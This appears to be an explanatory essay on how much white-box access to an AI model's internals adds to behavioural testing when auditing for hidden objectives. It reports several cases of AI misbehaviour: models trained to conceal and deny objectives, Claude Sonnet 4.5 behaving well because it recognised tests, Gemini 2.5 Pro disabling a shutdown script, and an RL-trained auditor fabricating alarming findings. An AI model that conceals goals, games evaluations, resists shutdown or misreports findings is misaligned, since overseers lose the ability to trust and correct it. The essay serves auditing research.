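# Measuring the incremental value of white-box access over behavioural testing

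## What is being compared, and why is a tool's own accuracy not enough?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model for faults that its developers, its users or a government would want to know about. One such fault is a hidden objective, which is a goal or tendency that a model acts on in some situations and does not disclose when asked. For example, a chatbot might favour one country's interests whenever geopolitics comes up, and deny doing so. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) includes whether a model has "an objective it wouldn't admit to if asked directly" among the questions an overseer would ideally be able to ask.

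Auditors can look for a model's hidden objective through behavioural testing or white-box access. Behavioural testing, or black-box testing, studies a model only through its inputs and outputs, including the written reasoning that many current models produce before they answer, where the developer shows it. White-box access is the ability to read or alter a model's weights and activations. The weights are the billions of numbers that training fixes, and the activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes using those weights while it processes a particular text.

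*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, argues that every audit should have at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. An auditor who can see the internals will therefore nearly always have behavioural results as well. The useful comparison is between good behavioural testing alone and the same testing with access to the internals added.

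Behavioural testing may also become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the team that studies the inside of models at the AI developer Anthropic, warns that reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. This is a good reason to develop white-box tools, but it doesn't show how much current ones add to behavioural testing.

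### Grades of access

Between a chat window and a full copy of the model lie several intermediate grades.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Chat only | Set the model's standing instructions, ask questions, hold long conversations |
| Prefilling and sampling control | Write the opening words of the model's reply and let it carry on; have it continue plain text, or write the user's next message instead of its own reply |
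| Training data | Search the material from which the model learnt |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples and see what behaviour surfaces |
| Activations | Read, and sometimes alter, the internal numbers for a chosen input |
| Weights | Run any computation on the model, including gradients, which show how the output would shift if a weight or an input changed slightly |

The rows are not strictly ordered, since an auditor might be able to search the training data but not see activations. Authors also label them differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" access for code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts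 training data as white-box. Casper and his co-authors class fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class it as grey-box unless the auditor can also rewrite the training objective. Readers of an audit therefore need the list of permissions as well as the label.

These intermediate grades can distort a measurement. If an auditor with every permission in the table finds more hidden objectives than an auditor with only a chat window, the difference may come from prefilling or from the training data, neither of which requires access to activations or weights. To attribute an improvement to the internals, an evaluator has to compare against a baseline, the best detection result reachable without the tool at a stated budget. The tool's incremental value is its improvement over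 that baseline. The budget matters because the hours an auditor spends on activations could also go into more behavioural tests.

Outside auditors have usually had little access to the models they evaluate. Charnock and colleagues report that developers often restrict them to black-box access, and that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had at most a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Access may be expanding. OpenAI began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in a secure on-site environment in November 2026, according to its report *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Auditors who can negotiate over access need to know which kinds are worth asking for.

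### What the tools give an auditor

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for each token, and the model turns the last list into a score for each possible next token. White-box tools work mostly on the intermediate lists.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations from labelled examples. It gives the auditor a score for one property, such as whether a statement is deceptive, and takes very little compute to run. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits activations into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. The auditor looks at which features are active and tries to interpret them. The logit lens applies the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer to show which words scored highest at that point in the computation.

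Steering alters a model's activations instead of reading them. In *AuditBench*, a benchmark for auditing tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between a model's activations on honest and dishonest responses, then added that difference to the activations while the model was answering. An auditor can compare the steered answer with the normal one and look for something the normal one left out.

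An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested whether an oracle could extract a secret word that the other model had learnt to hint at but never state. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) took activations from three depths of a model and asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles' answers can be vague or made up.

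A related tool translates an activation into text without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It found cases where the model's activations registered that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

### Planted flaws

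Scoring any of these tools requires cases where the truth is known, but nobody knows which released models have hidden objectives, if any do. Researchers therefore train models to have a known flaw and call them model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. They commonly train the flaw in first, then train the model not to disclose it.

In an auditing game, people or AI agents try to find a flaw in a model without being told what it is. A language model that does this with a given set of tools is called an investigator agent. Researchers can run the same agent many times with and without one tool, and the difference in its success rate estimates how much the tool adds.

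An auditing game also needs models without planted behaviours. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to act as an auditor. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, and then for success on targets that all had a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learnt to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang later changed the form of the reward, but they still had to include targets without planted behaviours to keep false alarms rare. A game in which every model has a planted behaviour cannot reveal this failure, because the auditor is always right that something was planted, even when it misidentifies the behaviour.

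### Judging a model and judging an action

Audit evidence informs two decisions. Before release, someone judges a whole model and decides whether to ship it, delay it or train it again. Once the model is running, a monitor judges a single output or action and lets it pass, blocks it or sends it to a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. Developers do both kinds of assessment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, covers fixed test sets and adversarial audits as well as monitoring in training and deployment.

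A gain on one decision does not carry over to the other, because almost everything about the measurement differs. An audit before release covers one model, and the auditor can spend days on it. A monitor may face an enormous number of actions, nearly all of them harmless, and has to be fast and use little compute on each. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that starts with activation probes and passes cases on to a model-based reviewer, with investigating agents and human responders at later stages.

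Monitoring and pre-release auditing also have different baselines. A probe used for monitoring has to improve on a language model that reads the transcript. In an audit, white-box access has to improve on everything a skilled investigator could learn from the model's behaviour in the same time. A probe that reliably picks out deceptive messages may be useless for auditing a model whose hidden objective has not yet affected any message. A week of expert work on activations might show whether the model has such an objective, but be no use for monitoring.

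### Counting hits and false alarms

The basic measures are easiest to see in a table of counts. In an invented example, auditors test 200 models, 20 of which have a hidden objective.

| Behavioural testing | Hidden objective | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 162 |
| Total | 20 | 180 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of flawed cases that the test flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound cases that it flags, here 18 of 180, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the flaw, here 20 of 200, or 10%.

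The reliability of a flag depends heavily on prevalence. In the table, 14 of the 32 flagged models have a hidden objective, or 44%. If only 1% of models had one, a test with the same two rates would flag 7 of the 10 models with a hidden objective in every 1,000, along with 99 of the 990 without one, so only about one flag in fifteen would be correct. Researchers who build model organisms choose the prevalence, but it is unknown for real models.

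Many tests give a score instead of a yes or no, so the auditor must choose a cut-off. Lowering it flags more flawed models but also more sound ones. The AUC (also called AUROC or the C-statistic) summarises performance over all cut-offs. It is the probability that a random flawed model scores higher than a random sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect.

The AUC depends only on how a test ranks models, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a test is well calibrated, about one in five of the models it gives a 20% chance of having a hidden objective should have one. A probe trained on a collection in which half the models are flawed might rank new models perfectly and still give probabilities far too high for a population where the flaw is rare.

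### Association and incremental value

The same auditors now use each of two white-box tools alongside behavioural testing, flagging a model if either method flags it. Tool A flags exactly the 32 models that behavioural testing flagged. Tool B flags the same 18 sound models but only 5 flawed ones, all among the 6 that behavioural testing missed.

| | TPR alone | FPR alone | TPR with behavioural testing | FPR with behavioural testing |
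|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 70% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Tool B | 25% | 10% | 95% | 10% |

Judged alone, tool A is far better, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.58 for tool B, counting ties as half. But tool A adds nothing to behavioural testing, while tool B finds five of the six models that behavioural testing missed, without adding false alarms. Real cases are less clear-cut. If tool B's false alarms had fallen on 18 sound models that behavioural testing had not already flagged, the combined FPR would have doubled to 20%, and whether tool B was worth adding would depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

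Medical researchers know this problem from blood tests. A substance in the blood can be strongly associated with heart attacks and still add nothing to age, blood pressure and cholesterol, if it rises and falls with them. B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a protein that the heart releases under strain, comes fairly close to this. Among patients with coronary artery disease, those with high BNP have more cardiac events and deaths. But *Circulating Biomarkers for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction in Patients With Cardiovascular Disease* (Wong and Tse, 2021) reviews research in which adding BNP to a model built on traditional risk factors raised the AUC for cardiac events by just 0.02.

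A similar problem can arise with activations, because a language model computes them from its input text and they retain much of that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* points out that an oracle can do well on a test by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and answering from the reconstruction. Its score would be real, but an auditor could have given the same answers by reading the transcript, which, like age and blood pressure, is available without the tool.

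Tripathy and Patel (2026), in *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, complain that the heart literature often conflates three increasingly strong claims: that a marker is associated with the outcome, that it improves prediction beyond the established risk factors, and that measuring it changes treatment and leaves patients better off. None of the 42 studies they reviewed randomised patients based on a marker's result, so the last claim was not tested in those studies.

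The same distinctions apply to audits. If a probe scores flawed models higher than sound ones, that establishes only an association, however high its AUC. The probe has incremental value only if auditors who already have good behavioural results can separate flawed from sound models better with it. Even then, the gain matters in practice only if it leads to a better decision about releasing a model or blocking an action. An evaluation of white-box access should therefore measure how an auditor's conclusions and decisions change when access to internals is added to good behavioural testing.

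## What can internals reveal once behaviour has been tested well?

White-box access can improve an audit only if an auditor can learn something from the internals that behaviour did not reveal. Two results from 2026 are both correct but seem to disagree on whether this is possible, because they make different assumptions about what the observer already knows. One is a short proof that activations contain no information beyond the text a model has processed. The other is a formula in which activations can improve an auditor's predictions.

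### Information in the activations

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, considers a monitor that watches one fixed model. Let O be everything an observer can see at the moment of judgement, such as the model's instructions and the conversation so far. Let A be the activations, and Y the thing to predict, for example whether the model will take a harmful action. The model computes A from O by a fixed rule, so O already settles what A is. It follows that

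I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning A when O is already known. An observer could replace any decision rule that uses A with one that uses only O by running the model on O first.

The proof requires O to include everything used to compute A. If the transcript omits developer instructions that the model received, the activations can carry information about them, and Gao asks evaluators to state any such omission. The proof also assumes that the model is known, whereas an auditor before release is trying to find out what the model is like. Two models, one with a hidden objective and one without, might give the same answers to every question so far but compute different activations. The text therefore does not determine the activations for this auditor, and seeing them may help show which of the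 two models is being audited.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, derived a limit on how much that can help. They suppose that an auditor wants to predict a model's yes-or-no answer to a new input:

gain in accuracy ≤ √( I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2 )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The transcript of the auditor's queries and the model's answers |
| V | The explanation the model gives when the auditor asks for its reasons |
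| W | The output of a white-box tool |
| X | A new input |
| Y | The model's yes-or-no answer to X |

The gain is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the transcript, the explanation, the new input and the tool's output, minus the best accuracy without the tool's output. Information here is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms; the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. If the tool's output provides 0.02 nats about the answer beyond what the other three provide, the gain is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Because of the square root, a quarter of that information still allows a gain of up to 5 points. At 0.5 nats the limit reaches 50 points and no longer restricts anything, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no answers right.

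The best predictor always picks the more probable answer. Learning W changes the probability of "yes", and accuracy can rise on average by no more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits the size of the change to the square root of half the divergence between the old and new probabilities. Averaging the divergence over cases gives the conditional mutual information.

The formula gives an upper limit on the gain in accuracy, and the real gain can be far smaller. If the transcript makes "yes" 90% likely and the tool's output moves that to either 85% or 95%, the auditor has learnt something, but the best guess is still "yes" in both cases, so accuracy stays the same. The formula also assumes ideal predictors, who ignore a useless tool, whereas a real analyst can do worse with a tool than without it.

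The two results are consistent. If the auditor in *Pando* knew the weights and could compute anything from them, W would follow from the weights and the queries, and the ceiling would fall to zero, as in Gao's proof. An auditor with full white-box access does have the weights, so in the sense of classical information theory it has nothing left to learn. In practice, though, nobody can find a hidden objective by looking at billions of numbers.

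*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) limits the observer to a family of predictors that it can run. The usable information in a source is how much the source improves the best predictor in that family, measured by the average log-probability assigned to the truth. In the paper's example, an encrypted message and its plain text are equally informative to an observer with unlimited computation, who can work out one from the other, but a human reader can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, whereas in classical theory no processing can create information. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals classical information.

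A small probe on a model's activations can use the results of the model's work on a long transcript, even if the probe could not do that work itself. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that a feature computed from an input adds no new information but can make existing information more usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of usable information, which is the information an observer can use in one variable beyond what another variable provides. If the second variable is a set of good behavioural results, this is close to a formal definition of incremental value.

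The increment therefore depends on what is reading the text. A probe might add a lot to a small text classifier and nothing to a strong language model that reads the same transcript, because the language model can infer most of what the probe detects. For this reason, Gao treats a gain over a stated comparator as evidence of "restricted predictive value", not as proof that the activations held privileged information.

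### The elicitation confounder

A tool can also appear to add information when it has only prompted a better question. Suppose an SAE shows an auditor a feature related to flattery. The auditor asks the model about flattery, and the model responds that it tends to flatter users. A colleague without the SAE would have got the same response by working through a list of common flaws. If the evaluator compares the auditor with someone who never asked about flattery, the evaluator will credit the SAE with what the question revealed. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder: when prompting alone could have recovered the behaviour, a white-box tool's apparent gain may come entirely from better elicitation.

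Elicitation can greatly improve the behavioural baseline. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective in its instructions, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep this confidential. When they questioned the model directly, it never admitted to the objective. They then fine-tuned it on 770 short examples in which it answers a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, then truthfully says whether the answer was right. None of the examples mentions hidden objectives. After this training, the same direct question separated runs with a hidden objective from runs without one almost perfectly. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden-objective runs caught with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98.

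This method requires permission to fine-tune the model, but the auditor never looks at its activations. The objectives came from instructions, so the method may work less well on objectives instilled by training. Plain questioning scored zero, so almost any white-box tool would have looked valuable by comparison.

### The Pando experiment

Zhong and colleagues designed *Pando* to remove the confounder by controlling a model's statements about itself. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions according to a planted rule. The three scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film, and violating a safety policy under varying degrees of oversight. Each input lists ten fields, such as a car's price or whether logging is on. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields.

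The researchers trained a third of the models to follow each decision with a faithful explanation that names the fields that mattered. They trained another third on decisions alone, and these models mostly give empty or made-up reasons when asked. They trained the rest to give confident but misleading explanations, based on a second rule that shares no fields with the real one. One of these models might refuse a request because logging is on, but say it refused because the user has tool access.

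An AI agent then sees a model's decisions on ten random inputs and has to predict its decisions on 90 others. Some agents see only the ten decisions. Others also see either the model's explanation or the output of one white-box tool on the same ten inputs. One language model turns this material into a rule and another applies it. The prompts stay the same throughout, so that only the added information differs.

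The gradient method scores how sensitive the decision is to each field. Relevance patching (RelP) refines this method by changing how gradients pass back through the layers. Circuit tracing builds a graph of internal features that leads from the input words to the decision. The table gives average accuracy on unseen inputs, and most entries have a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way.

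| What the agent receives besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
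| Nothing, with a search over decision trees in place of the language models | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the model explains itself faithfully, asking it works better than any white-box tool. But the agent with RelP did not see the explanation, so the experiment does not show whether RelP would have added anything to it.

With no explanation or a misleading one, RelP beat the ten decisions alone by 4.7 and 3.7 points, and the plain gradient by 2.9 and 2.6. The SAE, the logit lens and circuit tracing all finished within two points of the ten decisions alone, sometimes below. These gains are modest, but with only three queries RelP led by 10.1 to 10.3 points in the same two conditions, and its lead narrowed as the number of queries grew. White-box access seems to have served mainly as a substitute for more queries.

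RelP helped the agent more with identifying which fields mattered than with recovering the full rule. The F1 score for naming the right fields was 78.4% with RelP and 61.6% without explanations. For the most complicated rules, the gap in this score was 22.7 points, but the gap in accuracy was under four points because accuracy also required finding the exact thresholds. The accuracy figures might therefore understate how useful such a tool would be to an auditor who needs to know only whether a model's decisions depend on oversight.

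To find out why the gradient methods helped, the researchers examined the score each tool gave each field in the car scenario. Whether the planted rule used the field explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the plain gradient's, but only 2% in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended instead on which field was being scored, since some field names score higher than others whatever the rule. The SAE scores had a related weakness, because a feature for the BMW brand is active when the text mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. A gradient measures how the decision responds to a change in the field, which is much closer to what the agent needs to know.

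This analysis did not cover circuit tracing. The researchers had to cut its output to about 200,000 tokens to fit the agent's input, and they suggest finding better ways to present it. Circuit tracing may therefore have failed as much because of how its output was presented as because of the underlying signal.

The search over decision trees, which uses no internals and no language model, complicates the result. It generates 200,000 candidate trees, discards those that don't fit the ten known decisions, and predicts by a vote among the rest. In the misleading condition it reached 78.5%, against 78.7% for RelP, so a better analysis of the same ten decisions could have produced nearly all of RelP's apparent gain there. Without explanations, RelP still led the search by 2.6 points. The search has an unfair advantage because it is restricted to shallow trees over known fields, and an auditor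 of a real model wouldn't know that the rule had that form. Still, the ten decisions contained more information than the language models extracted from them, so a baseline that relies on one analyst can be too low.

More queries would probably have narrowed the gap too, especially if the agent could have chosen them. The researchers used behaviour alone to establish which fields mattered. They changed one field 10,000 times, held the others fixed, and checked whether the decision changed. The gradient approximates this test with little compute. Agents in *Pando* could not run the test because their queries were few and random.

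Zhong and colleagues also let an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours and $600 improving the tools. It tried 78 variants and gained one to two points over RelP, mostly within the margin of error, without finding a new kind of internal signal. They argue that tools which fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder audits. That seems reasonable for the tools they tried, though a two-billion-parameter model with neatly labelled inputs is very different from a frontier model with a hidden objective.

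### Internals over behaviour, and elaborate tools over simple ones

*Pando* measures how much access to internals adds to behavioural testing. Many other studies of interpretability tools measure whether an elaborate tool, such as an SAE, beats a simple probe with the same access. Either gain can be large while the other is zero. The first matters to an auditor deciding whether to ask a developer for access, and the second to an auditor who already has access and is deciding how to use it.

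Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, directly tested how much SAEs add to simple probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. In their "quiver of arrows" method, they tried five standard kinds of probe on each task, picked the one with the best AUC on validation data, and reported its AUC on separate test data. They then added probes built on SAE features to the options and repeated the procedure. Choosing on validation data matters because anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test result will find some that beat the standard probes by luck.

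With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance when data were scarce or one class was rare. They also did no better than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, which dropped to 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French.

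An earlier study had reported a small advantage for SAE probes, which the researchers partly reproduced by using a weak baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token and the ordinary probes still used only the last. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way of combining tokens. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

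Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on these new prompts. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new prompts, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when the researchers replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of this and other negative findings.

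*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In an artificial setting where the true features were known, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them but accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features an auditor would want.

SAEs may still be useful for audits despite these results. Training a probe requires labelled examples of the property, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective has none. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. For example, SAE features quickly exposed accidental formatting differences between Smith and colleagues' harmful and harmless prompts, although they think simpler methods might have found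 them with more time. The studies also provide little evidence about what internals add to behavioural testing, because every probe in them used activations and the results don't show how well a language model reading the same prompts would have done.

Research on comparing two models shows how easily the benefit of access to internals can be confused with the benefit of better behavioural analysis. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used an SAE to describe differences between models' answers, and found bigger differences at lower cost than two baselines built on language models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) then improved the language-model baseline and found that it performed about as well as the SAE method. Both methods analyse behaviour, starting from the models' written answers to the same 1,000 user prompts.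 The SAE sits in a separate model that reads those answers. Since neither method uses the internals of the models being compared, the result doesn't show that behavioural testing has caught up with white-box access.

Their experiments help show where internals might add something. Both methods detected that one test model had learnt to give risky financial advice, but neither detected that another had learnt to assume its user was a woman. The researchers found that this model had never stated the assumption in any of the answers, and that few of the prompts gave it occasion to. Kempf and colleagues think that access to internals could plausibly have revealed it. They also suggest a behavioural remedy, choosing prompts more likely to bring out such assumptions. An evaluator would have to try both approaches before crediting internals with a gain.

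### The case for internals

The best arguments for white-box access concern flaws that behaviour seldom reveals. Casper, Ezell and co-authors point out that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test, so they expect behavioural testers to miss failures that depend on unusual ones. Gradients let an auditor search for such inputs more efficiently. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. *Pando*'s results with three queries fit the argument that behaviour seldom reveals some flaws. Even a million queries may give an auditor almost no useful evidence if the model's objective affects behaviour only in rare circumstances.

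The argument identifies where white-box access is likely to add to behavioural testing, but does not measure how much it adds. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also leaves open in which contexts auditors need more than black-box access.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that internals can help reveal hidden objectives in particular. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and to deny having this goal unless the user gives a password. Questioning the model without the password does not reveal the goal. The team argues that a model that deceives strategically probably has to represent the truth it is concealing, so researchers can in principle find that representation in its activations.

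The demonstration is weaker than the argument because the odd word appears in the model's answers. An auditor who compared its physics answers with those of an ordinary model might well notice it. The argument is stronger for an objective that has not yet influenced any answer. The team also acknowledges that probes can pick out the wrong representation, and that they may generalise less well than language models, which have broad knowledge.

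An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the most practical support. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that the model showed a 0% misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the activations associated with being evaluated and subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. Access to internals therefore appears to have revealed misalignment that the behavioural tests had missed. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs, a more elaborate tool, did no better.

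The size of the gain is still uncertain. The account does not compare steering with the same effort spent on more realistic tests. Steering can also change behaviour through side effects, and Google DeepMind describes ruling these out as a core difficulty.

The same document reports a case where internals were unnecessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning, suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority, and told it that shutdown came first. It then always complied. They recommend trying the simplest methods first and using complicated ones only if those fail.

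### Rules for a fair baseline

All these comparisons depend on what the baseline was allowed to use. Gao says an evaluator should declare, among other things, the baseline's observable inputs, model type, data and compute. For audits, four things should be equal with and without the tool.

The evaluator should first match the queries, so that the white-box method and the behavioural baseline use the same inputs and outputs, up to the same moment. If the activations reflect instructions or reasoning that the baseline's reader never saw, the evaluator should give the reader that text too, or report that the gain comes partly from extra text. If auditors using one method can choose their own queries, auditors using the other should be able to as well. A tool that suggests good questions may still be worth having, but the evaluator should check whether a simple list of questions works equally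 well.

Behavioural testing should also get the same compute and time as the white-box method. Training an SAE takes a lot of computation, and reading its features takes hours of work. In the baseline, the auditor should be able to use the same resources for more queries, better prompts or, where permitted, fine-tuning. Results at several budgets are more informative than results at one, since RelP's lead in *Pando* more than halved between three queries and ten. If someone else has already trained the SAE, an evaluator can reasonably leave out the training compute, but should say so.

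Equal tuning effort is harder to enforce, because researchers tend to work hardest on their own method. The shifting win rates in Kantamneni and colleagues' study show how much unequal tuning can matter. An evaluator who tries twenty versions of a tool should try a similar number of versions of the baseline, use validation data to choose the best version of each, and only then look at the test results. Ideally, someone who wants the baseline to win would tune it.

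Finally, the same analyst, or the same investigator agent with the same prompts, should interpret both the white-box and the behavioural evidence. Otherwise the results may reflect an interpretability researcher's skill more than the tool's value. *Pando* met this condition, but its tree search shows that the condition is not quite enough, because a tool can look better than it is when the analyst makes poor use of behavioural evidence. The evaluator should therefore also report the strongest behavioural analysis available, and then give the tool's output to an analyst who already has that analysis.

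## How much does the AUC rise, and what does a rise mean?

An evaluator can measure a tool's incremental value by comparing two predictions of the flaw, one from behavioural results alone and one from the same results plus the tool's output. Medical statisticians evaluate blood tests this way, and the procedure needs little change for audits.

Suppose an evaluator has a collection of models, some with a planted hidden objective and some without. Behavioural testing gives each model a score, such as the share of an investigator agent's runs that ended in a report of a hidden objective. A white-box tool gives each model a second score. The evaluator sets some models aside and uses the rest to fit two logistic regressions, which are formulas that turn scores into probabilities:

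Baseline: log-odds of a flaw = a + b × behavioural score

With the tool: log-odds of a flaw = a′ + b′ × behavioural score + c × tool score

The evaluator then freezes both formulas, applies them to the models set aside, and subtracts the baseline's AUC from the other formula's AUC. If behavioural testing produces several scores, both formulas should include all of them. Otherwise the tool may get credit for information that the auditors already had.

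In many audits, a person or an agent weighs the evidence without a formula. The evaluator can ask auditors with and without the tool to estimate the probability that each model is flawed, and compare the AUCs of their answers. The difference also reflects any mistakes auditors make in using the tool, so it can be negative.

### A worked example with two scores

If the behavioural score and the tool's score are both normally distributed, an evaluator can calculate exactly how the tool's overlap with the baseline affects the rise in AUC. Let d1, the separation of the behavioural score, be the gap between its averages for flawed and sound models, divided by the standard deviation within each group. Let d2 be the same for the tool's score. Let r be the correlation between the two scores within each group, which is high if, for example, sound models with high behavioural scores also tend to get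 high tool scores.

For a single score with separation d,

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The √2 comes from comparing two random models, since the difference between their scores varies more than either score does. The best combination of the two scores has the separation

d = √( (d1² + d2² − 2·r·d1·d2) / (1 − r²) )

This is the two-score case of a formula that Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, give for any number of markers. It is easier to interpret when rearranged:

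d² = d1² + (d2 − r·d1)² / (1 − r²)

The behavioural score predicts a separation of r·d1 in the tool's score. Subtracting the predicted part of the tool's score leaves a remainder with separation d2 − r·d1 and standard deviation √(1 − r²). This remainder is uncorrelated with the behavioural score, so their squared separations add up when each separation is measured in standard deviations.

| Baseline AUC | Tool's own AUC | Correlation r | Combined AUC | Rise |
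|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 0.92 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a separation of 1, and 0.92 to a separation of 2. In the fourth row, r·d1 is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the tool's whole separation. The remainder is noise, so the tool adds nothing, even though it does far better than chance on its own.

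Such overlap is common when two tests respond to the same thing. Ling, Pai and colleagues studied a skin test and a blood test for latent tuberculosis, which both measure the immune response to the same bacterium, in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (2014). In their simulations, correlation between two tests within the infected and uninfected groups reduced the incremental value of the second test. A probe and a transcript reader that both react to suspicious wording would overlap similarly.

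More correlation doesn't always mean less value, though. The tool in the last row of the table is no better than chance on its own, yet it produces the largest rise over the 0.92 baseline. This can happen if the tool measures something that distorts the behavioural score. For example, some sound models might get high behavioural scores just because they talk a lot about politics. A tool that measured only the amount of political talk could not find a hidden objective, but it would let the auditor correct the behavioural score for that talk. Published AUCs for probes alone therefore don't show whether a probe adds anything.

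The first and third rows also show why a rise in AUC is hard to interpret without the baseline. The tool contributes the same independent evidence in both, but the AUC rises by 0.08 in one and 0.02 in the other. The weaker baseline misorders 24% of pairs of one flawed and one sound model, and the tool corrects about a third of those errors. The stronger baseline misorders 8%, and the tool corrects a little over a quarter of them. The two contributions are therefore much closer when measured by the share of errors corrected than by the rise in AUC.

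### Strong associations can classify poorly

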